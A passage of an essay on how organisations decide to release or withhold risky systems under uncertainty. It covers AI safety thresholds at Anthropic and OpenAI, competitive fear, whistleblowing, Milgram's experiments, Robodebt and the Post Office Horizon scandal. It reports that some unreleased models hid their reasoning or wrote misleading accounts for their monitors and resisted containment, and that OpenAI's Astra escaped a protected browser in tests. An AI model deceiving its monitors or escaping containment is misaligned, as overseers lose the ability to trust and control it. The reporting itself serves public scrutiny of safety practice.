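Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Most of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision, so the company seems to have reached the right answer on inadequate grounds.

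Ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold was less consequential than it sounds, because Anthropic had also done most of what crossing it would have required. At that level, its policy called for a security standard that the model already met and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from a model with goals of its own. Anthropic wrote that case anyway, as a report, and published it on 10 February, five days after the release. If it had declared the threshold crossed, it would have had to finish the report before the release.

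In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI gave good measurements more weight than uneasy impressions. Anthropic did the reverse when its measurements became alarming, giving more weight to the reassuring impressions from its survey. Both companies gave sensible reasons, and a benchmark that every new model passes can't rule anything out. But each time, the company gave more weight to the kind of evidence that allowed the release. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company could write down how much weight each kind of evidence will carry before it sees any results. Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold, saying only that it would expect "many".

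Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major release, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. These results are close to the first set of answers about Opus 4.6. According to the passage quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had last time, but it did not do so.

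This looks a little like the drift that Vaughan described. In February, Anthropic followed up on five awkward answers with five conversations, and for the next model it relied on the memory of those conversations instead of holding new ones. But this time it published the raw answers, which gave readers more information than the "none" it had reported before.

In *Claude Mythos the system card*, the blogger Zvi made the same complaint as the Challenger engineers. He said Anthropic was asking whether the results were consistent with a model below the threshold, when it should have asked whether they ruled out a model that had reached it. He thought they did not.

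Anthropic's written policy supported Zvi's position, at least in spirit. In the policy the Opus 4.6 system card refers to, Anthropic promised that if it could not show a model to be sufficiently far below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. That sentence concerned models at a lower safety level than Opus 4.6, so whether it applied is open to interpretation.

When Anthropic replaced the policy later that month, it admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, for example, its models pass most of the quick tests of knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they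 finish.

### "Cannot rule out": OpenAI's Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber-attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

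These conditions are also vague about how many systems count as "many" and how well protected those systems must be. A company that wanted to release quickly could have read them strictly and waited for complete proof before treating its model as Critical. OpenAI had only preliminary evaluations from the previous few days, along with expert assessments, but it began treating Astra as though it might be Critical. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored all the model's work as an agent for risky actions, and paused internal projects that did not meet the stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical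 capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

The doubt lasted 25 days, until OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running the browser.

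The argument for caution in August should depend only on what OpenAI knew then. A few weeks of testing could settle much of the question, and the possible harm was very large. The decision would have been sound even if Astra had turned out to be harmless, so judging it correct because the September finding confirmed it would be outcome bias.

The table compares the defaults in these cases.

| Decision | What somebody had to show | What happened while nobody could |
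|---|---|---|
| Shuttle launches, usual review | The boosters were ready | No launch |
| Challenger, January 1986 | The launch was unsafe | Launch |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The update was bad, by a measure that could block it | Launch |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | In effect, the model had crossed the threshold | Release, with a risk report five days later |
| Astra, August 2026 | The model was below the threshold | Tighter controls and a delay |

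The Opus 4.6 row is the most debatable. It reflects how weakly the survey supports the claim that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic would reply that it did make a positive case for that claim and also took precautions.

OpenAI can change the document that set its default in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI said that month that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were theoretical. Anthropic had replaced its own policy 19 days after it released Opus 4.6. A rule that nobody can apply with confidence needs rewriting, so neither revision is suspicious in itself. But people who redraft a threshold while one of their own models is close to it already know which answer would suit them, like the students who learned their side before they read the lawsuit.

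### What caution costs

OpenAI acknowledged that its handling of Astra had drawbacks. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, and warned that the extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive computer security and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced security work.

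When misuse is rare, even a fairly accurate check stops mostly legitimate tasks. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 tasks are malicious, and the checks stop 90% of these but also 5% of the rest. They stop 90 malicious tasks and 495 legitimate ones. The checks are still worthwhile if preventing one malicious task matters more than losing about five and a half legitimate ones, which is likely if the malicious task is an attack on a hospital network. But they do more harm than good if most of the malicious tasks are petty and the legitimate ones include finding security flaws that attackers would use.

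People also avoid unclear risks more than the numbers justify. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When they can win $100 by betting on either red or black, most people bet on red. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" for the same prize, most choose "black or yellow".

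No estimate of the mixture makes both choices sensible. Someone who prefers to bet on red must think that

P(red) > P(black)

but someone who prefers "black or yellow" must think that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and therefore that black is more likely than red. People who make both choices are simply choosing the bet whose odds they know, 30 in 90 the first time and 60 in 90 the second. This preference is called *ambiguity aversion*.

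Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 6% of fractures, and studies of an AI program put its miss rate somewhere between 2% and 8%, with an average of 5%. A clinical director who dislikes ambiguity compares the known 6% with the worst-case 8% and rejects the program. Over 10,000 fractures, the radiologists would miss 100 more than the program would, on average.

Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen surveyed the experiments in 2015 and found that people tend to avoid ambiguity when they face a small chance of a loss, but often prefer it when a loss is likely. People therefore tend to avoid ambiguity when deciding about a rare disaster. A company that expects to lose its market unless it gambles on an untested product may welcome ambiguity, though nobody seems to have tested this on AI developers.

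There are also reasonable arguments for avoiding ambiguous bets, and Ellsberg himself didn't think people who did so were being unreasonable. Someone may suspect that whoever filled the urn stacked it against them, and a hospital has similar grounds for suspicion when the vendor supplied the studies. As with the month of extra testing discussed earlier, a short trial alongside the radiologists can also be worth waiting for if it would narrow the range.

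These arguments justify running a trial or trusting the vendor's figures less, but not leaving the program unused indefinitely. They also apply to the radiologists. Many hospitals have never measured how many fractures their own staff miss, so the "known" 6% may be just as uncertain as the program's 5%.

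## Does fear push people to release too early or to hold back too long?

A clinical director who rejects an AI program because its miss rate is uncertain may simply dislike unknown odds. He may also be afraid of a lawsuit, his superiors or the program itself. Different fears push decisions in different directions. A company that fears its competitors tends to release early. Employees who fear retaliation keep their doubts to themselves, which usually has the same effect. Someone who fears blame chooses whatever is easiest to defend afterwards, and someone who fears the program doesn't use it.

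### Fear of falling behind

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model to strong reviews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was postponing work on advertising and other products so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to the Journal, executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

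The timing suggests that fear of Google hurried the release, but there is little evidence that it distorted the decision. Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of OpenAI's products, told reporters that the model had been in development for months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week. The employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which doesn't mean they thought it was dangerous. The same fear also led OpenAI to delay other products.

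Competitors' behaviour was one reason Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the government was unlikely to impose the same safeguards on everyone. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which had called the security needed to keep out the most capable states "currently not possible".

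In the new policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. But Anthropic changed the rule because of a forecast, and admitted in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

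One of Anthropic's board members contrasted the new policy's flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. The ropes save him, and a promise to pause has a similar purpose. It has to hold when competition makes pausing look foolish, so competition alone is a poor reason to drop it.

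The case for the change is stronger than that comparison suggests. As GovAI pointed out, the old promise was never absolute, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive could affect judgments like the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6. GovAI disliked the change at first but concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice. It still worried that other developers, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

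### When the race is a good reason to hurry

Fear of a rival can be accurate. Suppose two companies each choose between testing for six more weeks and hurrying. The table shows one company's gains, counting everything it cares about, including safety.

| | Rival tests | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 8 | 2 |
| Company hurries | 10 | 5 |

The company does better by hurrying, no matter what its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both hurry and each gains 5, although each would have gained 8 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Calmer executives would make the same choice, because neither company has misjudged anything. Only something that binds both companies, such as a law or an agreement that lets each check the other's compliance, would improve the result.

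Now suppose that a company that tests while its rival hurries would really gain 6, because the six-week delay would do it less harm than it feared. Testing is then the better choice. An executive who still believes the figure is 2 will hurry by mistake because fear has distorted his decision. So a company that cites the race as a reason to hurry should be able to say how much it would lose by delaying.

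Amodei says a few months often separate the leading American companies. He also estimates, according to Mathur, that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up almost half of a lead over an American rival but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. One of Amodei's reasons for not pausing AI development is that authoritarian states must not build it first. By his figures, that is a much weaker argument against a six-week delay.

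Rivals also slow down more often than people who make this argument assume. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model. Neither company waited for the other to agree. But these pauses lasted weeks, so they don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

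Executives may also fear investors, though there is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The evidence is weak because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and a rumoured breakthrough can also raise a share price.

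A company's promises about what it will do if its rivals behave well can help show whether it is using the race as an excuse. In February, Anthropic promised to delay development as needed if it had a clear lead, or if it had strong evidence that all its frontier competitors had contained the risk of catastrophe and it had not yet done so. A company that only wanted an excuse to hurry would have little reason to promise this. But Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions apply, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

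Amodei has since asked for a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reported that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how cautious the company thinks it can be if its rivals don't also wait.

Companies also create the race they fear. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate and a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, but thinks the example is less powerful from there. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's fear of falling behind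 does more harm than it seems to, because each time the company hurries, its rivals have more reason to hurry too.

### Fear of retaliation

A decision-maker can't weigh a doubt that nobody raises. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault, and that three employees would know about it if it existed. She hears no complaint. If each of them would speak up with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, their silence lowers the chance of a fault to almost zero. If that probability is only 30%, the chance of a fault is still about 8%. Assuming the fault is certain to cause the harm, this is above the 5% at which releasing the system breaks even, so she should hold it back. The weight she gives to silence should depend on how likely employees were to object, just as the weight she gives to a test that finds no failure should depend on how likely the test was to find one.

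In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature. OpenAI released former employees from the promise the same month.

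These agreements applied to people who were leaving, so their direct effect was to keep information from the public, not from OpenAI's own leaders. They may also have discouraged current employees from speaking up, since anyone who expected to leave one day had a reason not to become known as a critic. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter demanding "a right to warn" the public. According to the New York Post (2024), they wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories also wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

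California closed part of that gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for these reports.

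The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the authorities or to people inside the company who can act on the report. It does not cover an engineer in another department who notices a fault, or a safety researcher who calls a newspaper.

Some companies promise more. Anthropic says in its policy that it will protect staff from retaliation for reporting breaches and will not impose any non-disparagement clause that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

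Staff doubts reached the press again on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, those models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Employees who knew what releasing the models would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

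The sources' accounts are weak evidence that fear keeps doubts from reaching decision-makers, because they describe open arguments inside both companies, including over whether to train new models at all. The sources complained that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which a reporting channel will not fix.

The report can't show how common these doubts are either, because its sources were anonymous and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) had acknowledged in September that such warnings "are impossible to validate or appraise", and noted that critics accuse the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations. On the day of Mills's report, however, Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price for the first time in premarket trading, according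 to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

A few people speak openly. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, as Mills noted. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Neither example shows what a junior employee would dare to say, because the alignment lead is senior and Coxon had already left.

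An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, while Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If staff keep using a model that the public can't, the company avoids the risks of public release but not those of internal use.

### Fear of blame

A manager makes a *defensive decision* when he believes one option is best for his organisation but chooses another to protect himself in case something goes wrong. In 2019 Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer published a survey of 950 managers in a public administration. About 80% said that at least one of their ten most important decisions of the past year had been defensive. On average, they described about a quarter of the ten this way. The true figures may be higher, since people probably don't like to admit such things, but one organisation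 can't represent all organisations.

In medicine, defensive decisions usually mean more caution. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits and reported in 2005 that 93% practised defensive medicine. Most ordered extra tests or referrals. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had ordered a scan that the patient did not need. In the previous three years, 42% of the doctors had restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures.

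AI changes which choice seems cautious. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the bleed, 50% sided with the patient when an AI program had also missed it, and about 73% did when the program had spotted it. For the cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. The participants read a short description rather than sitting through a trial, but a radiologist who expects jurors to think like them has a reason to follow every warning from the program, including those she believes are wrong.

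Her hospital's managers may decide not to buy the program, because its warnings would be on record whenever a radiologist missed something, and the patient's lawyer could use them. Fear of blame can therefore lead staff to obey a system and managers to refuse to buy it.

Fear's effect on a release decision depends on which mistake people will notice. Suppose a system has a 4% chance of causing harm and, even accounting for that risk, releasing it is worth 2 to the organisation. The manager who decides gains 1 in reputation if the release goes well and loses 50 if it causes harm. She would lose about 1 on average by releasing the system, so she holds it back.

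Now suppose she would lose 5 for letting a competitor reach the market first. Releasing is then safer for her, even if the chance of harm is 8% and the organisation expects to lose 6. The head of an AI company has to explain lost leads to investors, while a hospital board rarely has to explain why it did not buy a program. Fear of blame therefore probably makes AI companies too hasty and hospitals too cautious, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

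### Fear of the system itself

People often abandon a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people and a statistical model forecast the same outcomes, such as how well business students would do in their course. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen how the model performed, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human.

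The effect does not come from a general dislike of machines. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants, who had not seen the algorithm fail, moved their answers 0.45 of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 0.30 towards other people's, on the 0-to-1 scale that Rosbach and colleagues used for the pathologists. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies in 2025 and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal attention. Otherwise they preferred humans.

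Whether one error justifies switching a system off depends on what the error reveals. Suppose a program has missed 50 of 1,000 fractures in trials, while radiologists miss 6%. If it misses the next one, its miss rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, which is still better than the radiologists' rate. But if the missed fracture leads someone to discover that the program fails with elderly patients in general, a problem hidden by the average, it may be right to stop using the program for those patients. Such a fault would affect patients at every hospital that uses the program, whereas a radiologist's bad habit affects only her own patients.

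### What it costs to wait for a safer car

In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the effect of waiting until such cars are nearly perfect. They compared allowing the cars onto the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They tested hundreds of different assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives in nearly every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

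A simplified calculation shows how delaying self-driving cars could either increase or reduce deaths. Suppose there are 40,000 road deaths a year and self-driving cars do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 400 deaths a year, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent 3,600. If the cars improve as quickly on public roads as in private testing, waiting a year leads to 400 more deaths and has no benefit. But if a year of private testing brought the 90% safer cars forward by even two months, that would prevent about 530 deaths, and waiting would be the better choice.

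An early release can also delay a technology's benefits by frightening people. In October 2023 a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

By September 2025, cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By the company's count, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, written mostly by Waymo employees and covering 56.7 million miles, put the reduction at 85%, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 99%. On serious injuries, Waymo's cars therefore seem to have reached roughly the level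 of safety that the strictest policy in RAND's model would have required before release. Keeping such cars off similar streets would lead to far more deaths than keeping out cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers.

RAND modelled deaths, however, and the driving record is too short to compare death rates. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so even at the human rate we would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers. This is the same 3/n rule that applies to clean test runs.

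Waymo's cars still make visible mistakes. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one of them hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Every car with that software shared the school bus fault, so a recall made sense. A single collision is much weaker evidence about the rest of the fleet until investigators know why it happened.

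Regulators can't apply Waymo's figures to other companies. Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with employees in the cars to monitor them. It withheld the descriptions of its crashes from the public versions of its reports to the federal regulator, so people in Austin who were afraid to ride had no good way to find out whether their fear was justified.

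## Why do people go along with a superior or institution they could question?

Unlike the public in Austin, who could not check Tesla's safety record, employees and officials can often check a claim, or at least ask who checked it, but accept it because of where it came from. Some obey a superior even though they think the order is wrong. Others keep a doubt to themselves because they would have to contradict someone who outranks them. Many have no doubt because they believe someone better qualified has already checked.

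### Obedience and the Milgram experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with a memory study. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, volunteers could hear him scream from the next room. Of 40 volunteers, 25 (62.5%) went all the way to 450 volts.

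Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of the versions and found that 43.6% of the 740 volunteers had gone to the maximum shock.

| What Milgram changed | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard version) | 25 of 40 |
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer read the questions | 37 of 40 |
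| The experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "volunteers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The volunteer chose the voltage himself | 1 of 40 |

People went along most often when someone else carried out the harmful act. Most participants in a deployment decision are in a similar position. For example, a purchasing officer who compares prices never sees the patient.

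Milgram also moved the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 people obeyed, six fewer than at Yale. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and the setting was not among the eight factors that mattered in the pooled analysis, though psychologists usually take the result as evidence that a prestigious institution makes people more obedient. The experiments are better evidence that a person in the room influences obedience than that an institution's name does.

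Critics of Milgram's experiments note that some volunteers doubted the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, based on unpublished work by Milgram's assistant, reports that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who didn't. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure to get high obedience and edited his well-known film to play down resistance.

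Others question whether the volunteers were obeying instructions. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings of the sessions. None of the fully obedient volunteers had followed the whole procedure of the supposed memory test. They broke its rules in 48.4% of the shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the man's screams, and the experimenter rarely corrected them.

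Milgram thought that people under orders stop feeling responsible for what they do. Stephen Reicher and other psychologists have instead proposed *engaged followership*, the idea that people go along because they identify with the cause, which in Milgram's experiments was science. According to Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, experiments have not always found this effect. If engaged followership is right, the employees most likely to go along with a bad decision at an AI company are those who believe most strongly in its mission.

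In a study published in 2009, Jerry Burger repeated the first part of Milgram's experiment but stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. So Milgram's finding was not just a product of the 1960s, but his 62.5% figure is not an estimate of how many employees would carry out a harmful order.

### Silence in front of a senior

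Aviation researchers call the difference in standing between a captain and a junior crew member the *authority gradient*. If the gradient is steep, the junior crew member may see a danger and say nothing.

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) tested whether 55 medical students would question a surgeon during a simulated operation. The students had learned to burn tissue before cutting it. The surgeon told some of them "Your opinion is important" and others "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." He then told all of them to cut without burning. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned him and did not cut, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%). Trainees' silence is therefore weak evidence that they agree with a surgeon who has discouraged questions.

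Juniors often hint at a problem without objecting to it. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), 59 students assisted a doctor, played by an actor, who kept trying to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell dangerously. Only 38 (64%) challenged him directly. The others asked questions or made suggestions. One student reported an oxygen level of 74% and added, "I think that's a little low." Students who never challenged the doctor read the level aloud about five times on average, compared with three for those who did. If the same thing happened in a meeting about deploying an AI system, the minutes would show that someone had reported the figures, even though no one had objected.

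The doctor was also supposed to say that he was ultimately responsible for what happened. All 21 students who failed to challenge him heard this, but so did 28 of the 38 who did. The other ten challenged him before he could say it, and would probably have spoken up anyway. The study therefore can't show that the phrase silenced anyone, although the videos show a few students backing away from the bed after hearing it.

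When an actor playing the patient's distressed sister was in the room, 17 of 20 trainee respiratory therapists challenged the doctor, compared with 6 of 20 without her. The researchers had expected her to distract the trainees and make them more obedient. Perhaps she made the patient's interests harder to ignore, though the study did not test this. If that is the reason, it matters that the people an AI system may harm are rarely at the meeting that approves it.

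Students in a simulation also have less to lose than employees, who may fear retaliation as well as embarrassment.

### "Somebody must have checked"

A person who assumes a check has already happened feels no conflict. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a fairly reliable robot had already marked the defects it found. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard, so the people working after the robot probably looked without paying full attention.

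If a first check misses ten faults, a second inspector who performs like the people working alone would miss 1.6 of them on average, while one who performs like the people following the robot would miss 3.4. The second check is still useful, but about twice as many faults get through as the organisation expects.

This kind of trust is partly sensible. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that people are more likely to reduce their effort when their partner performs well. Earlier experiments found no such reduction when the partner was moderately reliable, and people sometimes work harder to make up for a weak one. Trusting the first check does more damage when that check was worse than its reputation or never took place.

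### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon system are two of the best-documented cases of deference to a computer system. Robodebt compared records and did a simple division, and Horizon was accounting software. Neither learned from data, as today's AI does. The decisions are still comparable to those about AI, because in each case officials had to choose whether to keep using a system used to accuse people of owing money, and people who could have questioned it relied on the standing of the institution behind it.

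From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government calculated welfare debts by *income averaging*, which meant spreading a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. But benefits depend on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly receives a full benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if he earned $500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates that he was entitled to only $250 a fortnight. It then bills him $250 for each of the 13 fortnights he received benefits, a total of $3,250 that he does not owe.

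The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

Officials had raised legal doubts before the scheme began. In June 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, set out the plan in a memo that did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, asked for its own legal advice. In November it learned that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. It did not pass that advice on, the broadcaster SBS reported.

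A briefing for the minister, Scott Morrison, mentioned in February 2015 that the law would have to change. A cabinet proposal soon afterwards said no change was needed. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he had not asked why the change was no longer considered necessary. Morrison rejected the finding.

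Once the scheme was running, official reviews made it look more thoroughly checked than it was. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 without settling whether averaging was lawful, and the government then cited his report to defend the scheme. That September, lawyers at the Department of Social Services sought advice to justify the practice while others questioned whether it was lawful, as Neilson (2023) describes in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The scheme lasted until late 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

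Deference explains only part of this. According to the text in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote of a rushed implementation and of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. An official who hides advice is not deferring to anyone. But she also described how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", which is deference to rank. The assumption that somebody had checked probably mattered most further down, among the staff who sent the notices and the recipients who paid them.

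### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office, which the British government owns, introduced the Horizon system in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of theft or fraud. It won more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal.

A change in the law made this easier. A 1984 act had required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial to prove that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that courts instead presume the computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary, according to Computer Weekly. The Post Office had told the commission in 1995 that prosecuting would be difficult without such a presumption, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to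 rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. The change took effect in 2000.

Defendants could in principle challenge the presumption with little evidence, as Counsel points out, but that evidence was in records held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon. Many sub-postmasters also recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else was having trouble, which gave each of them reason to think the fault was their own.

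Even a very reliable system can mislead a court. Suppose that each year software errors create false shortfalls in 0.1% of 10,000 branches, and ten sub-postmasters steal money. Ten shortfalls are then false and ten are real, so a shortfall alone indicates only a 50% chance of theft, even though the system is correct for about 99.9% of honest branches.

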